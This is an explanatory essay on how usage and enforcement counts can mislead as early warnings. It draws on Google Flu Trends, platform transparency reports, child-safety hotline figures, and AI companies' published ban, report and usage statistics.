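The best-documented attempt to use query counts as an early warning is Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, which estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already collected doctors' reports of how many of their patients had flu-like symptoms, but took one to two weeks to publish them. Google could count searches within about a day.

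*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Flu Trends was built. The team counted each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States by week and by state. They then divided each count by all searches from the same place in the same week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like flu. Flu Trends therefore used more information than a bare usage count provides, namely the words of each search and the total number of searches.

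Next, a program measured how closely each search's share had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. The program had no information about flu. Most of the best matches were sensible, such as flu complications and cold remedies, but the top 100 also included searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter. The team ranked the searches by how well they matched and found that the top 45 together gave the best estimates. Accuracy fell steeply after the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

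The final model had one input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The team chose the two constants, β₀ and β₁, to fit the CDC's past figures.

Ginsberg and colleagues then tested the model on 42 weeks of data they had set aside. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would be a perfect match. During the 2007–08 season, it gave the CDC reliable estimates one to two weeks before the official ones appeared. But they warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert, and that worried healthy people might inflate the figures in a pandemic. They meant the estimates to prompt investigation, not to replace the doctors' reports.

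#### The missed pandemic

A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009, a few months after Flu Trends launched. Flu Trends missed the first wave. Olson and colleagues found that its national estimates stayed below the normal level from May to August. Over the whole wave, Flu Trends registered about 3 per cent of the extra illness that doctors reported.

In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC traced much of the failure to changes in what people searched for. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and about their symptoms, made up 48 per cent of the volume in the model. In 2009 people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness would have predicted. The season may have mattered too, since the model was trained on five years of winter flu and people who fall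 ill in summer may use different words.

The two studies also show how misleading a correlation can be. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 for the first wave, leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage. Olson and colleagues kept those weeks, started the period four weeks later, and got a result equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. A correlation measures only whether two lines rise and fall together, so an estimate that moved at the right times but a thirtieth as far would still correlate well and never set off an alarm. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend also checking when an outbreak starts, when it peaks and how large it is.

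#### The overestimates

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 search queries, most of them directly about flu and its symptoms. The new model's training data included the first months of the pandemic, and it tracked the autumn wave well at national level.

Flu Trends then began to err in the other direction, and from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The worst errors came in the winter of 2012–13. According to Olson and colleagues, Flu Trends estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6 per cent of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 6.1 per cent. It put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late, and estimated the season's extra illness at 2.7 times the official level. Its estimates were still highly correlated with the official figures, as they had been before.

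Frightening news stories may have sent healthy people to Google that winter, but they don't explain two years of overestimates. Google's own changes probably contributed. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone with a cold might then click on a suggested flu search that they would never have typed. Google never published the full list of searches in the model, so outsiders couldn't check how much difference these changes made.

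The overestimates mattered more because a better forecast was available. A simple forecast from the CDC's own figures, even though they arrived late, had an average error about a third smaller than that of Flu Trends.

#### The repairs

Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015. By then other researchers had found ways to make the searches useful. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) describes a model that combined Flu Trends with past flu levels and constantly updated the relationship between them. Its errors were 16 to 53 per cent smaller than those of a model that used past flu levels alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a similar method that adjusted the weight of each search term as new data arrived. Once it included past flu levels, it needed only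 14 of 100 search terms each week on average.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics were too harsh because most compared Flu Trends with the CDC's final figures, which officials don't have when they need an estimate. The CDC's first figures for a week are incomplete, and it revises them as late reports come in. This is a fair point, but Flu Trends was less accurate than even the first figures. Its average squared error was 2.5 times theirs, leaving out the winter of 2012–13. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate with official and Google data from the previous few weeks, the error fell by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures and arrived sooner.

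All three repairs rely on a separate, regular measurement of flu that shows when the search-based estimates are wrong. An AI operator usually has no equivalent, since no agency publishes a weekly figure for how much of a chatbot's use is unapproved. To estimate that share, the operator would have to read the content of a random sample of requests at regular intervals. Without this check, her baseline could be as bad as Google's in 2012 and she would not know it.

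### Why AI baselines move so quickly

AI use has also been changing in more ways at once than flu searches did. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, tries to separate how many people use chatbots from how intensely each person uses them. It reports that ChatGPT went from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, so a baseline from January would have been useless by the summer.

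The different measures did not move together either. In the year to November 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, but traffic to its website grew only about 1.5 times. Epoch AI thinks it more likely that people moved to the phone app, which the web-traffic figures leave out, than that the average person was using ChatGPT half as much. Use per person was rising within the app, where ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in November, 6 per cent more than in March. Gemini's users spent 11 minutes a day in its app, more than twice as long as before.

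Minutes miss something as well, because newer models can process many more tokens in the same session. Epoch AI couldn't say how many tokens the average user accounted for, or how much of the total came from a small group of heavy users. This matters because total tokens are a product of several numbers:

tokens = users × sessions per user × tokens per session

If users increase by 10 per cent, sessions per user by 20 per cent and tokens per session by 50 per cent, the total number of tokens almost doubles. The first two changes could be an ordinary quarter's growth, and a new model could easily account for the third.

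Growth also varied by country. ChatGPT's daily users in India increased sevenfold in a year. In the United States, the share of registered voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5 per cent in early summer to 38.9 per cent in November. A company that set its baseline from American customers would have mistaken the growth in India for a warning sign.

Some growth didn't require people to seek out a chatbot. Epoch AI thinks Meta's assistant probably reached a reported one billion monthly users because Meta put it into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI couldn't tell how many of those users meant to use it and how many triggered it once by accident.

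An operator can keep separate baselines for users, sessions per user and tokens per session, along with a dated list of product changes. If tokens double in the week the supplier switches to a model that writes longer answers, while users and sessions stay level, she has a likely explanation before calling anyone. If sessions per user double in one department and nothing on the list explains it, she knows which department to call.

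## What platform transparency reports showed

Search engines and social networks have published transparency reports with counts about their own services for much longer than AI companies have. The reports come out every few months and mostly cover government requests, rule enforcement, or usage. Some of the counts revealed changes that outsiders couldn't otherwise have seen, but others rose and fell mainly because the company had changed its own practices.

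In April 2010, Google launched an online tool that showed how often each government had asked it for user data or to remove content. In its launch post, Google (2010) predicted that more transparency would lead to less censorship. *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data* (Claburn, 2010) reported that US authorities had made 3,560 requests for data and 123 for removal in the second half of 2009. Brazil had made the most requests of both kinds, with 3,663 for data and 291 for removal, according to TechNewsWorld.

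The tool gave no denominator, such as the number of users in each country, so readers couldn't tell whether Brazilian officials were unusually demanding or Google's services were unusually popular in Brazil. Requests also varied in size. Consumer Watchdog noted that 128 US removal requests in the next half-year covered 678 items. By then Google had begun to publish how often it complied with removal requests, which it did fully or partly in about 82 per cent of cases.

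### Geofence warrants

The clearest success came eleven years later and involved geofence warrants, which order a company to search its location records for every device that was near a given place at a given time. Police usually seek a warrant for someone they already suspect, but with a geofence warrant, as Criminal Legal News explains, they start from the crime scene and look for possible suspects. Google was the main target because it held precise location data from hundreds of millions of devices.

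In a December 2019 court brief, Google reported that geofence warrants had increased 15-fold from 2017 to 2018. In a letter published by the Brennan Center, civil-liberties groups cited the brief and asked Google for half-yearly counts, which they called "vital ammunition in the fight for privacy". Google released its figures on 19 August 2021. In *Geofence Warrants*, POGO, one of the groups behind the request, credits the coalition with prompting the release.

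Google counted 982 geofence warrants for 2018, 8,396 for 2019 and 11,554 for 2020, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands* (2021). The number grew more than eightfold in 2019 and by another 38 per cent in 2020. At times, geofence warrants made up about a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Federal agencies accounted for only 4 per cent of them, so a watchdog that followed only the federal government would have missed nearly all the growth.

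This count worked well for three reasons. Police have to serve each warrant on Google, so the company couldn't raise the count by searching harder for warrants. Google also reported one kind of request separately, and its early growth would have been much harder to spot in a total of all US warrants. And the technique was so new that the count started close to zero, which meant ordinary growth in Google's business couldn't explain the increase.

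The figures left out how many people each warrant exposed. A search for phones at a rural petrol station at 3 a.m. counted the same as a search for phones around a crowded stadium. Google also didn't report how often it had resisted requests that were too broad, and a count of warrants doesn't measure how many solved a crime or led police to an innocent person.

Outsiders could still use the figures to check an official record. The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021) compared them with the California justice department's public database of warrants reported by police agencies. According to Governing's *Geofence Warrants Missing from California DOJ Transparency Database*, Google counted 1,537 geofence warrants from California in 2019, but agencies had reported only 168 warrants that mentioned Google at all. Google pointed out that it counted warrants by the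 court that issued them, while the database left out agencies from other states. That may explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, it would have to account for about nine in ten of the warrants Google counted.

The count reached the public late for an early warning. By the time Google published it, the steepest growth was over and the legal challenge was under way. Google's own lawyers had described the trend twenty months earlier. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019, and a geofence warrant led police to Okello Chatrie.

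Chatrie's case reached the US Supreme Court, which ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, when they obtained his location data from Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people keep their expectation of privacy even if they opt into Google's location history, while Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no such expectation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In 2018 the court had already protected phone companies' location records covering days or months. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the new case concerned only a few hours of data.

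Police therefore need a valid warrant for such data, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether the warrant in this case was valid. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether police had shown probable cause and described the search precisely enough.

Google's count of these warrants may no longer reflect how often police use them. A Congressional Research Service paper (2026) cites an October 2024 Forbes article about Google's plan to stop sharing location data with police. If Google's count has dropped since then, that plan could be the reason, and police may have turned to other companies.

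### Why removal counts mislead

In 2018 Facebook and YouTube began regular reports on how much content they removed for breaking their rules. Unlike warrants, these violations don't arrive in the post. The company has to find them, so the count depends on its detection effort, meaning how hard and how well it looks:

violations found = uses × share that violate × share detected

Suppose a service has 100 million uses a month and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100,000, break the rules. If the company detects 10 per cent of these violations, it reports 10,000. If it buys better software and detects 30 per cent, it reports 30,000, although the amount of abuse has not changed. The table adds two cases in which abuse rises.

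| Case | Share violating | Share detected | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000 |
| Better detection | 0.1% | 30% | 30,000 |
| Three times the abuse | 0.3% | 10% | 30,000 |
| Twice the abuse, weaker detection | 0.2% | 5% | 10,000 |

A reader who sees only the last column can't tell the second case from the third, or the first from the fourth. The number of banned accounts that AI companies report is ambiguous in the same way.

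Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often attributes changes in its counts to changes in its own detection or enforcement. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives this explanation for increases in removals of organised hate and child nudity, and for decreases in removals of spam and incitement to violence.

In early 2025 Meta deliberately reduced its detection effort by turning off some automated systems, requiring more certainty before removing a post, and relying more on users to report less serious violations. Removals fell by as much as 50 per cent, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). But Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that users saw about as much prohibited content as before in most categories. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to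 0.07–0.08 per cent, and violent content from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Anyone who had only the removal counts would have concluded that Facebook had much less prohibited content than before.

Removals fell partly because Meta was making fewer mistaken ones. The formula counts everything a company removes as breaking the rules, but Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Software bugs can also affect the counts. Meta has blamed them for a jump in appeals against spam removals in one quarter and a drop in removals of organised hate in another.

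Even a single removal can be hard to count. When Facebook deletes two pictures from a four-picture post, it counts two pieces of content. If it deletes the whole post, it counts five, one for each picture and one for the post.

Companies have also published the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. Facebook's figure for hate speech was over 97 per cent in 2021. If a company finds 97 hateful posts itself, users report three more, and nobody notices another 900, the rate is 97 per cent, even though the company has found fewer than one in ten of them. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate doesn't show what the company misses, and called a different measure, prevalence, the most important one.

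### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all use that is of a given kind. Meta calculates it from views:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated total views

To measure prevalence, Meta samples views from across the service, and human reviewers decide whether the content breaks the rules. At least two people review every item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) gives the example of a prevalence of 0.18 to 0.20 per cent for nudity, which means that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of prohibited nudity. The sample includes posts that Meta's software missed, so improving the software doesn't raise prevalence, and lowers it if the software removes more posts before people see them.

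Meta samples views rather than posts to measure what people are exposed to. A post that a million people saw is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person saw. Facebook (2019) compares this method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

Measuring rare violations takes a large sample. If 0.1 per cent of views break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten violations, but chance could easily make it six or fourteen. With a sample of a million views, the estimate would usually fall between 0.094 and 0.106 per cent. Something common can be measured with a much smaller sample. If a quarter of the requests to a council's rubbish-collection chatbot now come from the housing office, a random sample of only 100 requests would usually put the share between 17 and 33 per cent, which is imprecise but more than enough to justify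 a phone call.

#### YouTube's violative view rate

In 2021 YouTube began publishing a similar measure, the violative view rate, the estimated percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for. According to Barnett, a program first gives each video a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for videos more likely to break the rules. YouTube then divides views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one, and takes a random sample from each. Trained reviewers watch the sampled videos.

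YouTube samples more heavily from the risky groups because the estimate is least certain there. It corrects for this by weighting each group's violation rate by the group's share of all views. Barnett illustrates the method with an invented population and a daily sample of 4,000 views.

| Group | Share of views | Views sampled | Violation rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 2,098 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
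| Low risk | 10% | 828 | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 584 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| High risk | 1% | 256 | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| No score | 4% | 234 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| All views | 100% | 4,000 | | 0.20% |

The daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, which a simple random sample would need almost 6,900 views to match. Every day YouTube resets the sample sizes according to the violations it found in each group over the previous 90 days, so if prohibited videos start to appear among those with low scores, the sampling shifts towards low-scoring videos. Barnett suggested that YouTube also consider a 30-day window, since a 90-day window may respond too slowly when violations are changing quickly.

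An AI company could adapt this design by using a program to score conversations for risk and then reviewing a random sample from each risk group. The company would have to include conversations scored as safe, because otherwise it would measure only the kinds of abuse that the program already detects.

According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the share of views that went to prohibited videos was between 0.63 and 0.72 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 and between 0.08 and 0.09 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. About two thirds of the fall came in the first six months. The rate also halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, from about 0.20 to 0.10 per cent. Viewers may have seen half as many prohibited videos, but Google says it keeps improving its method, so outsiders can't rule out that a change in measurement caused part of the drop.

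#### What the reviewers checked

Barnett judged the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He had internal documents and interviews to go on, but not YouTube's data or code, and he didn't assess the scoring program or the quality of the human reviews. He also made a slip that shows how easy it is to misread such small numbers. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01 per cent, but his own table has 0.18 per cent, eighteen times as much. (The margin of error was 0.01 percentage points.)

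Meta has had two reviews of its content moderation metrics. The first, published in 2019, was by an academic group chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, whose members were independent but paid. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), a summary written for Facebook, says the group found the measures reasonable and compared prevalence to the way police measure crime. The group also asked for figures on how accurate Facebook's decisions were and how prevalence varied around the world. The accounting firm Ernst & Young later examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly. It expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly, and a prevalence estimate depends on those labels.

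Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, compared Meta's quarterly data files with one another, which neither review had done. Each file also contained figures for earlier quarters, which should have been the same in every file. In seven consecutive files, from the third quarter of 2021 to the first of 2023, an average of 3.6 per cent of the old entries had changed, and Meta didn't explain why. The file for the quarter that Ernst & Young examined was one of the better ones, with 27 of 2,192 entries changed. Grimm once worked at Meta and is a harsh critic of the company, but anyone with the files can repeat the comparison.

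#### What prevalence still hides

Detection effort also affects measured prevalence, because reviewers have to recognise the violations in a sample. Meta reported that the measured prevalence of violent content rose in 2024 after it trained reviewers to label such content more accurately. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in the measured prevalence of nudity, violence and bullying largely to changes in training and review. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a further rise to such changes: the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

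In that document, Meta also announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next report. That report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that find prohibited content its older systems missed. That may well be right, but if Meta changed its enforcement and measurement at about the same time, outsiders can't separate the two effects. A company could deal with this by having old and new reviewers label the same sample for one quarter and publishing both results.

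An average over all views also does not show who sees the content or how bad it is. A death threat that only its victim reads adds one view, while a mildly indecent photo may add a million. Meta publishes only an upper limit for some rare violations. In late 2021 it reported that terrorist propaganda made up "at most" 0.05 per cent of views on Facebook, so prevalence could have risen tenfold, from 0.004 to 0.04 per cent, without changing the published figure. It gave no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation.

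### The child-safety hotline

The main public figures on child sexual exploitation online are counts of reports. US law requires online companies to report exploitation they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but doesn't require them to look for it. In 2023 Apple, which didn't proactively scan for it, filed 267 reports, while Meta filed more than 84 per cent of the 36.2 million that the hotline received. That gap is too large to be explained by differences in customers' behaviour alone.

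The hotline's total fell to 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of that fall came from a new counting rule. Since March 2024 large platforms have been able to bundle reports about the same viral material, and Meta was the only one that did so that year. If people share an image 100 times in 24 hours, Meta now files one report instead of 100, with the details of every share inside it. In testimony to Congress, NCMEC's chief legal officer converted the bundles back into incidents and arrived at 29.2 million (Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*). The fall of 15.7 million therefore splits in two:

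- Bundling: 29.2 − 20.5 = 8.7 million.
- Fewer reported incidents: 36.2 − 29.2 = 7.0 million.

Souras thinks encryption is the most likely cause of the second part. Between December 2023 and summer 2024, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger, which prevents the company from reading messages. Adjusted for bundling, the number of incidents Facebook reported fell by about 6.9 million. Google, X, Discord and Microsoft also each filed at least 20 per cent fewer reports, and NCMEC couldn't explain why.

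NCMEC says the fall doesn't mean fewer crimes took place. The timing of the encryption supports this, but the count can't show whether the number of crimes changed. NCMEC was also asking Congress for stricter rules, so it had an interest in blaming the platforms.

Bundling meant that police no longer had to open a hundred reports about one image. It also meant that report counts could not be compared directly with those from earlier years, and analysts could correct for this only because NCMEC had kept the number of incidents inside the bundles. An AI company that changes how it groups violations could publish both the old and new counts for a year so that readers can compare them.

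The hotline's figures on AI are even more distorted. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and then, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, to 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models and supplied no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. Without Amazon's reports, the total still grew about sixfold in 2025, rather than 22-fold. NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in which offenders had possessed, made or tried to make such material with AI.

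New laws can have the same effect as new detection. Reports of adults approaching children online for sexual purposes rose from 546,000 in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2025, after Congress made reporting them mandatory. NCMEC says the law contributed to the increase.

A rise in reports per user can also have more than one cause. Grimm found that the hotline's total had grown by about 3.9 million reports a year over a decade, and argued that growth in social media accounts was the main cause. But reports per 1,000 accounts also rose, from about one to almost eight. Account growth can't explain that higher rate, but more abuse or better detection could.

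One check that did work well was Grimm's comparison of the number of reports companies counted as sent with the number NCMEC counted as received. For seven companies, almost all the yearly figures were within 5 per cent of each other. The largest gap, in 2020, was for the owner of Pornhub, which explained that it had submitted the same reports several times to be safe. Two parties that count the same messages can catch each other's errors, but neither count includes abuse that nobody detected.

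### The EU's standardised reports

The Digital Services Act requires platforms in the EU to publish transparency reports. At first each company chose its own layout. In November 2024 the European Commission adopted common templates, with the first reports using them due in early 2026. The templates set the same categories and reporting periods for all platforms, which makes their figures much easier to compare.

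The duty also led companies to publish details they hadn't always published before. Meta says its EU reports break down requests from national authorities by country and alleged violation. It says they also cover removals that followed reports from users and trusted flaggers, organisations that regulators recognise as expert at spotting illegal content. The unexplained changes that Grimm found in Meta's old figures stopped just as the law was taking effect. The legal duty may have made Meta more careful, but the company rounds its figures, which could hide smaller changes.

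Common templates can't supply data that a company doesn't collect separately. In its EU report on Facebook for April to September 2024, Meta acknowledged that it couldn't always provide figures for Facebook alone. The templates also don't account for differences in detection effort. If one platform reports twice as many removals per user as another, it may have twice the abuse or may catch more of it. A prevalence estimate would help, but Maynard points out that Meta publishes its own voluntarily, not under the EU's law.

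In 2026 Meta began publishing its voluntary reports every six months instead of every quarter, partly to match the EU's timetable. The reports still give separate figures for each quarter, but a rise in January now isn't made public until at least the summer.

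## What AI companies publish about use and abuse

AI companies publish enforcement counts, such as the number of accounts they ban, and separate figures on what people use their chatbots for. To find out what share of use is abuse, a reader would have to divide the enforcement counts by total use, but the companies seldom publish total use for the same period.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the six months before. The table compares the two periods, using the July and January editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

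| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

User growth alone could explain the increase only if Anthropic's user base had also grown almost eightfold in six months. That is unlikely, but Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers alongside its ban counts, so outsiders can't rule it out. If the number of users doubled, bans per user still roughly quadrupled, which would mean that either a larger share of users broke the rules or Anthropic caught a larger share of those who did.

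Banned users appealed about as often as before but won three times as often. This could be because Anthropic started banning accounts on weaker evidence, because the staff who review appeals became more lenient, or because they worked through a backlog of older cases.

Mistaken bans probably don't account for most of the rise. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. That would leave 10.2 million sound bans, compared with 1.4 million in the previous half-year. The true number of mistakes may well be lower, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

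The total also combines bans for very different offences. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service, or its rules on which countries it serves. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who used Claude to write malware, and a fraudster with 5,000 accounts counts 5,000 times. A crackdown on unsupported countries could have produced much of the increase without any change in dangerous use. A breakdown by reason would show whether that happened, but Anthropic's page doesn't have one.

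Anthropic's reports of child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline seem to have grown more slowly than its bans, from 5,005 to 15,079. If more users were the only cause, both should have grown by about the same factor. But 5,005 is a number of "pieces of content", while 15,079 is a number of reports, each of which can contain many files. According to NCMEC, the hotline received about 2.9 files per report across all companies in 2025. At that rate, Anthropic's 2026 reports would contain about 44,000 files, almost nine times the earlier count, and the reported content would have grown about as fast as the bans. OpenAI's reports contain about one piece of content each, so a threefold rise is perhaps the better guess for Anthropic.

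One clear improvement in the 2026 figures is the split by detection method. Hash matching produced 12,614 of the reports. It turns each uploaded file into a digital fingerprint and compares that with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, so it can't find new ones. A separate program that looks for new material produced 2,018 reports, and another 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. (These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.) If Anthropic improves the program next year, readers can see how much of any increase in reports came from that program.

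### OpenAI's reports and police referrals

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the hotline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't give total numbers of users, conversations or banned accounts. It made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to a New York Times figure that Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn quotes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

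If both figures count the same thing, reports rose by about 70 per cent in a year, and growth in users could explain all of it. ChatGPT had fewer than 400 million weekly users in January 2025. By August 2026 it had more than a billion, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. OpenAI made very roughly one report in six months for every 8,000 weekly users. Anthropic's page doesn't give the figures needed to calculate the same rate, so OpenAI's total, which is eight times as high, doesn't show that its service attracts more abuse.

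OpenAI's page also counts government demands for user data. It lists 620 that didn't seek the content of chats, 146 that did, and 28 emergency requests. Like Google's count of geofence warrants, these figures don't depend on how hard the company looks for abuse. They could become a useful series for tracking how police use chatbot records if OpenAI keeps the categories the same.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September over possible violence. The company tells the authorities when it judges that a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations. It also didn't say which countries received the referrals, how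 many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest.

With a billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every five million users. That could mean that few people discuss violent plans with ChatGPT, that OpenAI misses most of those who do, or that it sets a high threshold for calling the police. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, and a user need not name a target, a method and a time. If staff begin to refer vaguer threats, the count will rise without any change in what users write.

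OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies his guilt. A court released him on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so his detention began around 20 June. If OpenAI's tip led to the arrest, the tip came before the third quarter and isn't one of the 200.

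OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to including any particular figures. Even a count of referrals alone would become more useful once there was a second period to compare, and more useful still if OpenAI also noted any change in its criteria.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

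Companies that report to the CyberTipline fill in a form with a checkbox for "Generative AI". Amazon's scans of its own training data produced nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the hotline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, or 78 per cent. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Amazon's explanation became public only in January 2026, when Bloomberg reported it. Amazon said its software had been matching training data against known images of real victims, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

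Some may not have concerned abuse. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately used a loose standard for a match, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn reports that NCMEC learned about the false positives only a week before the article appeared.

NCMEC has since broken down the reports that didn't come from Amazon. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, they included:

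- more than 145,000 about users who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt;
- more than 133,000 with too little information to show what part AI had played;
- more than 30,000 about users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abuse material;
- more than 12,000 about material that other companies found in training data;
- more than 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material;
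- more than 3,000 about other uses, such as exploitation through chat.

About one in 200 of the 1.5 million reports involves people making or keeping AI-generated images, the category most readers of the headline probably had in mind.

The checkbox also misses AI-generated material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked just over 11,000. The count of ticked boxes, though far too high for one purpose, was therefore far too low as a count of AI-generated files. The other reports still describe serious crimes, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims whom offenders depicted in AI-generated material.

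The count worked as an alarm, but the follow-up failed. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon's AI division went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025, and Fallon McNulty, who runs the hotline, called the volume "really an outlier". Pfefferkorn asks whether NCMEC pressed Amazon for an explanation and, if so, why the answer took so long to come out. She argues that a form with several boxes would have prevented the confusion. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form but that companies decide how much to tell it. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make its reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

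### The usage dashboards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish studies of how people use their chatbots. In each study, a language model sorts the conversations, and the company's staff don't read them.

Google describes its procedure in the most detail. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks of April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode (a chatbot inside Google's search engine) and unpaid use of the Gemini API. Suppose a housing officer asked Gemini to draft an eviction letter. Software first removes names, addresses and other personal details, and a program labels the chat as work. A Gemini model then writes a short summary, perhaps "drafting a legal notice to a tenant", and the system discards the full text. Another program groups similar summaries into a cluster and summarises it. Finally, a model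 matches the cluster to an occupation and a task in O*NET, an American database of what people do in each job.

Google's researchers tested the procedure on artificial conversations for which they knew the right answer, and compared the model's labels with those of human raters. They judged the procedure at least as good as human experts, though its results were less certain for narrow tasks than for broad groups.

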